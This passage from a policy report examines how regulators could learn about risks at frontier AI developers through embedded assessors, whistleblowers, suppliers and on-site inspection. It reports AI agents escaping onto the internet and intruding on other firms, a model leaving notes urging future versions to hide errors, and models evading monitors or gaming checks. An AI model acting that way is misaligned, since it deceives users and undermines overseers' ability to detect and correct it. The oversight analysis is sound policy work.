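More is known about the terms for Apollo and Transluce, which can be compared with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The details in the table come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and statements by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

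| | Forum's minimum | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not specified | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems and records | The same as for senior employees who assess comparable risks | What it needs for agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | A handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only; unedited chains of thought; selected tests and many transcripts |
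| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Only for a limited time, to protect critical interests such as security and privacy | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
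| Other limits on publication | None | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models for internal use only |

The letter sets three further conditions. Assessors must be independent, with no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings. A developer should host several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. It must not retaliate against an assessor for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and the assessor needs funding it can still count on after reaching such conclusions.

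OpenAI has met the condition about several organisations, at least in number. Transluce is also taking no money from OpenAI except to cover computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce accepted terms that fall well short of it. Transluce may have judged that a weak pilot was better than none, especially since it expects broader access in 2027.

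For a regulator, the ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging term in the table. The prototype behind most of the damage in July was an internal model. If Transluce found in January that a similar model was deceiving its testers, the finding would go to OpenAI and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public report would cover only released models.

The rule about staff conversations still lets Apollo report some of what it hears. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor skips certain training runs. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will likewise publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. A regulator could base a formal request on the refusals, because they would show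 what a well-informed assessor wanted to examine but couldn't.

### Criticism of the terms

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that talking with staff helps assessors find their own blind spots.

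The events of May support her argument. The team that saw agents reaching the internet may well have discussed it in messages, and someone who could search those messages might have noticed the problem before the security leaders did. An assessor who can only interview approved people depends on the list including an engineer who knows about the problem.

Employees on the list may also hold back, and those who aren't on it can't easily speak in confidence, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any who approach it.

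OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

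OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be careful, because an assessor could take valuable knowledge to a competitor without copying any files. But it could reduce this risk without choosing whom an assessor may interview. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, company-owned devices and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised.

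Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, goes further and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of it. That is a fair objection to calling the results independent assurance, but the assessors may still find things that no outsider could.

### Four claims that Apollo will test

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims made by the developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. These claims are examples of what an assessor can check only from inside the company.

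1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

To test the claim about training, an assessor needs to know which behaviour the company rewarded. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever its program passes a set of checks, and it learns to alter the checks instead of fixing the program. The finished model might hide this habit well, but the training records would show that it was rewarded. Apollo Research wants assessors to see the training tasks, the reward signals, the model's attempts, intermediate versions of the model, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI has published an example of what such records can reveal. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors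 from users.

Outsiders can do part of the testing for the second claim, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it looked for sabotage by coding assistants. An assessor inside the company can also test unreleased models and base the tests on tasks that agents do there, which makes it harder for a model to recognise them as tests.

The claim about internal use is almost impossible to check from outside, since only the developer has the logs. Even an assessor inside the company could miss rare attempts at subversion when reading a sample of them. If Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen agent transcripts and found no attempts, it still couldn't confidently rule out a rate of just under one in 1,000. At a company whose agents complete a million tasks a month, that rate would mean almost 1,000 attempts monthly. To find out whether any transcripts are missing, Apollo would have to talk to the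 people who run the computers.

To test the last claim, an assessor needs models' unedited chains of thought and a set of cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved. The claim fails if the monitors catch the cases in which the model wrote something suspicious but miss those in which it didn't. This test is worth repeating for every new model because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra writes fewer incriminating things than its predecessor.

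The AI Office could test some of these claims itself. Its right to employee-level access during an evaluation would help with the second and fourth, and it could request training records to check the first. Internal use is the hardest to check, because the office would need to know where to look, and the AI Act may not cover a model that the company hasn't released.

Even Apollo's access is in dispute. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's whole scope as part of one model's training. On that reading, Apollo could say something about the first claim for one model, but very little about internal use. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

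Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A regulator with a right to see Apollo's requests and OpenAI's answers could have settled the question quickly.

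### Who hears about a serious finding

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publication: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the assessor would keep editorial control and say whether a deletion affects the conclusions. The autumn summary of OpenAI's monitoring review met neither condition.

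Charnock and colleagues also describe four arrangements for a concern that can't wait for a report. There may be no procedure, or the assessor may take the concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government body. They would start inside the company and, as embedded assessments mature, have assessors take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to government as a last resort.

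Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions first to OpenAI's executives and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. The published terms do not mention a regulator. The AI Evaluator Forum also asks for prompt and unfiltered communication with boards and "other privileged oversight bodies", but does not say whether these include regulators.

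So embedded assessors do well on only one of the four questions that apply to every monitor. They see far more than an outside regulator, but they can't compel OpenAI to show them anything. A company that dislikes an assessor's report can decline to invite it back, so an assessor that wants future access has a reason to keep quiet, much as in Tirole's model. Assessors also have a reason to be candid, because a research organisation with a reputation for hiding findings would soon be useless to everyone. Their findings reach people who can act inside the company, but nobody outside it is sure to hear of them in time.

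### Three ways the law could connect them to a regulator

A law could require assessors to report certain findings to the regulator. This duty would override any confidentiality clause. It would also partly protect the assessor's relationship with the developer, since the assessor could truthfully say it had no choice but to report. British bank auditors have had a similar duty since 1994, after the fraudulent bank BCCI collapsed.

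Legislators would have to decide which findings assessors must report. A duty to report only incidents wouldn't have covered the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic, because no one had yet reported an agent exploiting them. If assessors had to report every weakness, the AI Office's safety staff would soon be swamped. A workable rule might require assessors to report any weakness that could let agents avoid monitoring on a large scale if the developer hasn't fixed it within 30 days, or immediately if an agent is already exploiting it.

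A second possibility is a protected channel, which would allow assessors to report concerns to the regulator without requiring them to. The law would void any contract term that forbids such reports and penalise a developer that retaliated by suing the assessor or cutting off its access. California's protection for people who report risks covers certain employees of the developer, so an outside assessor may not be able to rely on it. A channel is more flexible than a duty because the assessor can report a worrying pattern that fits no legal definition. But the assessor must decide whether to report and so takes the blame for the decision. An organisation that hopes to return next year might therefore decide that a concern isn't serious enough to report.

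The law could also give the regulator a right to the assessors' working papers, including notes, test results, and requests the developer refused. The regulator could then read the assessors' unedited record of what they saw. Courts can sometimes obtain such material already. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

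Assessors who work only on the developer's devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, may have no working papers of their own to give the regulator. A regulator's right to those papers would therefore need to come with a duty on the developer to preserve them unaltered. The regulator could check this by having the assessors take away a hash of their notes at the end of each day.

The regulator would also have to consider whether the developer learns of its request. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors should notify the developer of any legal demand for their information unless the law forbids it. This is reasonable in a private lawsuit, but a developer that knew which notes the regulator had read could tailor its answers to match them. The regulator should get the developer's answers first, or have the power to keep its request secret for a while.

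### Whether companies would then grant less access

The main objection to all three is that developers would let assessors see less. Charnock and colleagues warn that even without new duties, a voluntary system exposes participating companies to legal and reputational risks, while those that refuse face none. Some participants might withdraw or narrow the access they offer.

OpenAI's monitoring review gives this some support. METR and Redwood got deep access to OpenAI's code and accepted tighter limits on publication than in some earlier evaluations. They haven't said that they accepted the limits in exchange for the access, but a company has an obvious reason to want such limits when it shows outsiders its weaknesses.

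A legal duty to report could leave the regulator better informed even if developers responded by restricting assessors' access. Suppose, as an invented example, that assessors with broad voluntary access find 60% of a developer's serious problems, and the regulator hears in time about a tenth of those, or 6% of the total. If the law then required assessors to report and the developer cut back their access, they might find only 30% of the problems, but the regulator might hear about 80% of those, or 24% of the total.

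The regulator learns of four times as many problems as before. But the assessors find only half as many, so the company gets fewer warnings and probably fixes fewer problems. A reporting duty can therefore give the regulator more information and still make the models less safe. If the developer cut access so far that assessors found fewer than 7.5% of the problems, even the regulator would learn of fewer than it did under the voluntary system (7.5% × 80% = 6%).

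Nobody has measured these percentages. The loss of access would probably be smaller if the duty covered only serious problems that the developer had been given time to fix, because most findings would then stay between the assessor and the company. Staff might also speak more freely if the law protected their names.

The objection is much weaker if access is compulsory. A law could require every large developer to admit assessors on minimum terms, so that a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by refusing. Illinois already requires developers to hire an auditor and give it what it reasonably needs, although it doesn't require embedded access. A developer could still answer slowly or send assessors to staff who know little, but an unexplained refusal would break the law, and a regulator could investigate it.

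The EU's AI Office has put out a call for experts for a workshop on embedded evaluations. Any experts it appoints for its own evaluations would report to the office instead of the developer. People from METR or Apollo who had just worked inside OpenAI would be among the best qualified, but that work could count against their independence.

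## Employees, affected firms and suppliers as sources

Embedded assessors see what their agreement with a developer allows. Employees can often see more, and some outside companies hold records about a developer that the developer can't edit. None of them can compel disclosure. The table gives an example of what each source might know and why it might keep quiet.

| Source | A fact that a records request could miss | Main reason to stay silent | Who usually hears first |
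|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | A monitor has skipped one team's training runs for months, and nobody wrote it down | Risk to their job, shares and career | A colleague or manager |
| Organisations harmed by an incident | An intrusion that the developer hasn't yet linked to its models | Having to admit weak security; lawsuits from their own customers | Their security staff, then perhaps police |
| Cloud companies | A group of servers missing from the developer's list of systems | The developer is a big customer | The developer |
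| Chip makers | Where chips went after a reseller bought them | Lost sales; trouble over their own exports | Their sales staff |
| Insurers | A private warning from the developer about a possible claim | Confidentiality; publicity could bring claims they must pay | Their claims department |
| Business customers | An agent used a password that it had no permission to use | They depend on the model and don't want to alarm their own clients | The developer's support desk |
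| Journalists | Staff objected to a launch, and managers overruled them | Protecting their sources; fear of a libel suit | The public |

### Companies that hold part of the record

Victims often have excellent evidence of an attack but little idea who is behind it, as Hugging Face did in July. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic discovered its models' three intrusions through its own review of test runs, so apparently no victim had traced an attack to the company first. A regulator could collect reports from many victims and compare the times and technical traces with a developer's logs, which a single victim can't do. Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according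 to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

Cloud companies may hear of an attack before the developer does, because people who complain about an attacking server usually contact the owner of its internet address, which is often a cloud company. These complaints can reveal incidents far too small for compute accounting to detect. But by reporting a developer, the largest cloud companies could hurt their own investments as well as lose a customer, since Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI.

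Chip makers have similar conflicts of interest. In their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed was smuggling restricted chips. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the investigators, after which the case went to another department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and the episode doesn't prove that Nvidia concealed anything. Still, a regulator that relies on a chip maker for information about a customer should remember that unfavourable information may harm both companies.

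Insurers can also be sources, because liability policies commonly require a company to tell its insurer promptly about anything that might lead to a claim. A developer could warn its insurer about a model's escape while its lawyers were still debating whether they had to tell the regulator. The date of the warning would show when the company began to take the matter seriously, though a developer that insures itself would leave no such record.

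Business customers see how models behave in real work. If an AI agent misuses a password at a bank, the bank has its own log of what happened, while the developer may have filed the bank's complaint as a routine support request. Some of these customers can reach the AI Office through the EU's complaints channel for companies that build products on a model, but many will prefer to have the developer fix the problem privately and give them a discount.

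### What the law offers employees who report

Employees can tell regulators more than other sources can, but they often risk the most by doing so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law had offered him little help because the risks he feared weren't illegal.

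Four sets of rules are now relevant, one of which is still a bill. The table draws on the text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, and The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

| Rules | Who has protection | What they may report | Contractors and outside assessors | Status |
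|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California's general law | Any employee | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | No | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of a breach through their work, including former staff and job applicants | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act, or an attempt to hide one | Contractors yes, assessors probably | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
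| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Contractors yes, assessors unclear | Pending in Congress |

SB 53 might not have protected members of the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May if they had reported it. An engineer who warned the Attorney General of a danger would have been protected only with reasonable cause to believe that it resulted from a "catastrophic" risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths in a single incident. Few people would have risked their careers on that claim because they saw agents exchanging messages. Sayidali and colleagues treat this threshold as the limit of SB 53's protection for safety warnings, but any employee may also report a breach of the law. A developer that breaks its own published safety framework breaches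 SB 53, so an engineer who reasonably believed OpenAI was doing this could have reported it, and knowing the framework well would have helped.

It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53 covers. LawAI writes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. Contractors lost their protection as the bill went through the legislature, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to find a problem. SB 53 also gives outside evaluators no protection from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. New York's general whistleblower law does better, since it includes contractors and covers significant danger to even one person.

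A developer that dismisses a whistleblower in California risks a penalty of only $10,000, but the employee can also sue. The employee first has to show that the protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation is frightening other employees.

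SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody told them. Employees may use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee who reports an honest hunch and loses their anonymity could therefore be left without protection under SB 53.

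The EU's rules cover more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive protects contractors, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who might face retaliation at work. To be protected, a source needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive applies. An engineer who reports an unreleased model could therefore be protected even if a court later decided that the AI Act exempted the model. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and staff can send the source questions through an encrypted inbox.

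These protections work through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but would struggle to get a French or Irish court to reverse a dismissal in California. California's SB 53 lists the state's Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients of reports, and doesn't mention foreign regulators. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets employees and contractors disclose trade secrets in confidence to report a suspected breach of law, but only to American officials or a lawyer. The researchers who know most about frontier models therefore have the weakest protection when they contact the EU regulator, which has the strongest powers to test those models.

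The federal bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without requiring a catastrophe or a broken law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to The Legal 500, Grassley tried in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still negotiating over the defence bill. If Congress passes neither by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, the sponsors will have to introduce their proposals again. Sources disagree about whether Grassley's bill covers contractors. The Legal 500 writes that it does, while Sayidali and colleagues present their coverage as an improvement made by the amendment.

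### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a suspected leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies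 leaking anything confidential, and the three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

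OpenAI gives a different explanation in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described. It denies that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published the evidence, and METR declined to comment.

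Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished safety advocacy or responded to a real breach. Both may be partly true, because a company looking for a reason to remove a critic can find a genuine violation. The case also doesn't clearly test whistleblower law. Judging by their public statements, none of the three had gone to a regulator, and SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to METR. Balesni did discuss his concerns with a board member and a senior executive, which might count as a protected internal report if the danger was great enough.

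Other OpenAI engineers can't check either account, so even a modest suspicion that Korbak lost his job over his contact with METR may discourage them from talking to outsiders, whichever side is right. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say the company's communications have made former colleagues afraid to speak. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that some also fear their phones will be searched. These reports are plausible, but they come from one side of the dispute, and nobody has published figures on how many people have stopped reporting problems.

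A count of reports could also mislead. Suppose OpenAI's internal channel received eight reports in the summer and four in the autumn. Even if employees were just as willing to report, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about one time in five. A regulator would need several quarters of figures and some idea of how many problems there were to report.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside assessment, but in November it signed agreements with four assessors, on narrow terms. It is harder to find out whether engineers now speak freely to those assessors. Clear rules would help, and Korbak wants companies to write down how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. When it announced in October that METR's staff would get employee-like access, it said that employees should share information with them,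 except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the best-known study of how corporate fraud comes to light in 2010, as *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of more than $750 million between 1996 and 2004, and worked out who had exposed each one. Among the frauds that someone other than the company's management revealed, the shares included:

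- employees, 17%
- the media, 13%
- regulators of particular industries, 13%
- auditors, 10%
- the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has the formal job of policing the stock market, 7%.

No group exposed as much as a fifth of the cases. Of these five, employees exposed the most, but a regulator that relied on them alone would have missed most of the frauds. The SEC exposed fewer than the newspapers did, despite its subpoena power and specialist staff.

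In 82% of the cases where the study could name the employee who exposed a fraud, that person claimed to have lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

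The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. In later work, the same economists estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. A different mix of sources may also expose AI incidents. Investors and analysts routinely read company accounts, but hardly anyone outside a developer reads agent logs. Employees are therefore probably more important as sources in AI, and the media less effective unless an employee or a victim contacts them.

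The SEC has since set up its own reward programme, which pays 10–30% of the penalties in cases above $1 million. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under this programme with companies that similar state laws already covered. In 2022, they estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by roughly 12–22%, so rewards may prevent violations as well as reveal them.

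Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 pays whistleblowers, and according to The Legal 500, the federal bill wouldn't directly do so either. If rewards were a share of fines, their size would differ greatly between the two laws. At the SEC's rates, the largest penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, would bring an employee $100,000 to $300,000, which is small compared with the shares Kokotajlo stood to lose. The SEC itself would pay nothing in that case, because it rewards tips only when penalties exceed $1 million. A fine of €600 million under the AI Act would bring €60 million to €180 million, enough to lead some people to invent a violation or delay reporting one until it grows. A flat payment for information that proves important would avoid both extremes.

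Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received more than 24,000 whistleblower tips in its 2024 financial year, and over 14,000 of them came from two people. An AI safety unit with 40 staff would need a quick way to filter out tips from such senders. It should probably also exclude embedded assessors from rewards, because no developer would willingly let in someone who could earn a large reward for reporting it.

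### When press coverage makes products safer

News coverage can drive customers away from a company. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether that risk is enough to make developers invest in safety when there is no formal regulation.

In the model, a user decides whether to adopt a developer's product without knowing whether it is safe. The developer gains *b* if the user adopts the product, but making the product safe costs *c*. The user can accept every product, reject every product, or follow a news outlet. A careful outlet identifies the developer's conduct correctly with probability *q*, and its readers pay for the investigation. A careless outlet is free to follow and is right half the time. Over many rounds, users and developers copy whichever strategies have earned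 the most.

Suppose that all users follow the careful outlet. A safe developer earns *q* × *b* − *c* on average, while an unsafe one earns (1 − *q*) × *b*, because the outlet sometimes clears it by mistake. Safety therefore pays only if

(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*.

If adoption is worth 100 and safety costs 40, the outlet has to be right more than 70% of the time. If safety costs 80, that threshold rises to 90%. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Safe products spread only if reports are accurate enough, and the accuracy required rises with the costs of safety and investigation. If either cost is too high, cooperation between users and developers collapses.

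The press can also lose paying readers if its reporting makes products safer. Suppose a safe product is worth 10 to a user, an unsafe one does harm worth 20, and the careful outlet is right 80% of the time and charges 1. When half of all products are unsafe, a reader gains 1 on average, while someone who trusts every product loses 5. When 90% are safe, the reader gains 5.8, but someone who trusts every product gains 7. Users then stop paying for journalism, and developers can start neglecting safety again, much as they do in Tsebelis's game when inspections become rare.

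In one example of this pressure, OpenAI dropped contract clauses against criticism by departing employees in 2024 after an investigation by the news site Vox, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention. Those clauses were in documents that a journalist could read and quote, but the technical design of a model is harder to report accurately. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story about Astra "confused", readers had no way to judge whether he was right.

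The model also depends on the people at risk being able to refuse the product, which neither Hugging Face nor the owner of the German wiki could do. Press coverage can still matter in such cases if it leads a regulator to act, and the Commission has admitted learning of some incidents from the press.

### From a tip to evidence

Suppose an engineer tells the AI Office that a developer's monitor has skipped one team's training runs since August. The office can't fine anyone based on that message alone, so it has to find evidence to support the claim without exposing the engineer.

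1. **Protect the source.** The person who receives the tip should store the engineer's name separately from the message and give investigators only what they need. They should also ask how many people know the fact. If only four do, a request that repeats the engineer's wording may identify the source within an hour. The engineer shouldn't use a company device, and after the OpenAI dismissals the office shouldn't assume that a personal phone is safe either.
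2. **Corroborate the tip quietly.** Investigators can compare it with earlier incident reports, the developer's published claims, complaints from victims, or the notes of an outside assessor. They should also ask the engineer what would show the tip to be wrong. Perhaps a second monitor covers that team, and the engineer has never heard of it.
3. **Use a formal power to get the records.** The office can request a list of everything that the monitor did not cover this year, for all research teams, and put the same question to several developers. The request has to state its purpose, but it doesn't have to mention a tip. Because the office can't order a developer to retain data about a model, it should ask early for a hash of the relevant logs, so that later changes would show.

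Corroborating a tip is worth the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 tips are true, and that a check confirms 80% of true tips and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. It would then confirm 16 true tips and 8 false ones, so a confirmed tip would have a 67% chance of being true. A second confirmation from an equally accurate check would raise this to 94%, provided the checks are independent, which they would not be if they relied on two employees who had heard the same rumour.

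Some false tips are honest mistakes, so the laws protect people who had reasonable grounds for their belief. The EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but those who do so anonymously are hard to punish. Regulators can protect developers better by keeping a suspicion confidential until records support it, so that a false tip creates some paperwork for the developer but doesn't damage its reputation.

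Partial tips are probably more common. An employee may accurately describe the failure of one safeguard without knowing about another. The regulator shouldn't discard such an incomplete report, because two partial reports from different sources can fit together, as Hugging Face's attack logs and OpenAI's files did in July.

A regulator should consider a source's motives when deciding how carefully to check a tip. A competitor may want to delay a rival's launch, a dismissed employee may be angry, and an investor may have bet on a fall in the share price, but any of them may still have seen a real problem. The regulator should ask for details that it can verify without the source, and should check what the source left out. A developer that reports a rival's unmonitored agents might have the same problem, so the regulator should request the same records from both.

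Some true tips have no effect because the authority that receives them can't use them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the office receiving a report about an escaped model must understand it, test whether it is true and decide what to do. California's Attorney General has announced that he is hiring an AI expert, which should help with the first two tasks. Deciding what to do may be harder. LawAI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An engineer could therefore report a catastrophic danger, keep their job because of SB 53, and find that neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority has clear power to stop it.

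## What banking, nuclear power and aviation show about inspectors on site

A regulator would depend less on tips if its own inspectors worked inside the company. Several industries already allow this, and Charnock and colleagues cite American rules for on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

The person checking safety on site may work for the regulator or for the company. Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants work for the regulator, but in aviation the regulator delegates some of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. These delegates may know the design better than any official does, and the regulator doesn't have to hire them. But the manufacturer pays their salaries, and a delegate who reports a problem may delay a product that colleagues are trying to finish. An AI regulator with few experts might want to deputise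 a developer's safety staff in the same way. It would need to hear from them directly instead of through their managers, protect their jobs, and keep enough experts of its own to check a sample of their work.

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has no such conflict over pay, but years at one plant could make anyone reluctant to cause trouble for people they see every day. If every plant has residents, their effect is hard to measure because there are no plants without them for comparison. Banking offers better evidence because regulators have opened, closed and moved offices, and have examined some banks in person and others remotely.

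### How regulators watch a bank

In off-site surveillance, examiners analyse the reports that banks file. In an on-site examination, a team visits the bank, interviews managers, watches staff at work and reads internal records. Dedicated teams monitor the largest American banks all year, and some of these examiners are residents, with desks inside the bank.

A single bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, Michael Hsu wrote in a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. Hsu headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, until February 2025.

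Examiners inside a bank can see when it follows a rule but defeats the rule's purpose. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), by the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, gives an example from the first international capital rules. Banks had to hold capital against credit lines of more than one year but not against shorter ones, so they began to offer many lines that lasted just under a year. These complied with the rule but were riskier than the mix of shorter lines that regulators presumably had in mind when they wrote it. The public couldn't see the change, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and wrote about it.

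Tarullo has also heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" credit lines but informally assure customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these lines, so a regulator needs someone inside to spot them. A frontier developer could create a similar problem by splitting one major change to a model into several minor ones.

### What visits add to the reports

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, four Federal Reserve economists tried to measure what examiners learn beyond the figures (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. Examiners rate each company from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory).

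The economists predicted each rating from the company's previous rating and its financial data, rounded the prediction to a whole grade, and compared it with the examiner's actual rating. Their models explained 70–80% of the variation. If examiners also learn things that aren't in the data, their ratings should differ more from the predictions when they have better access.

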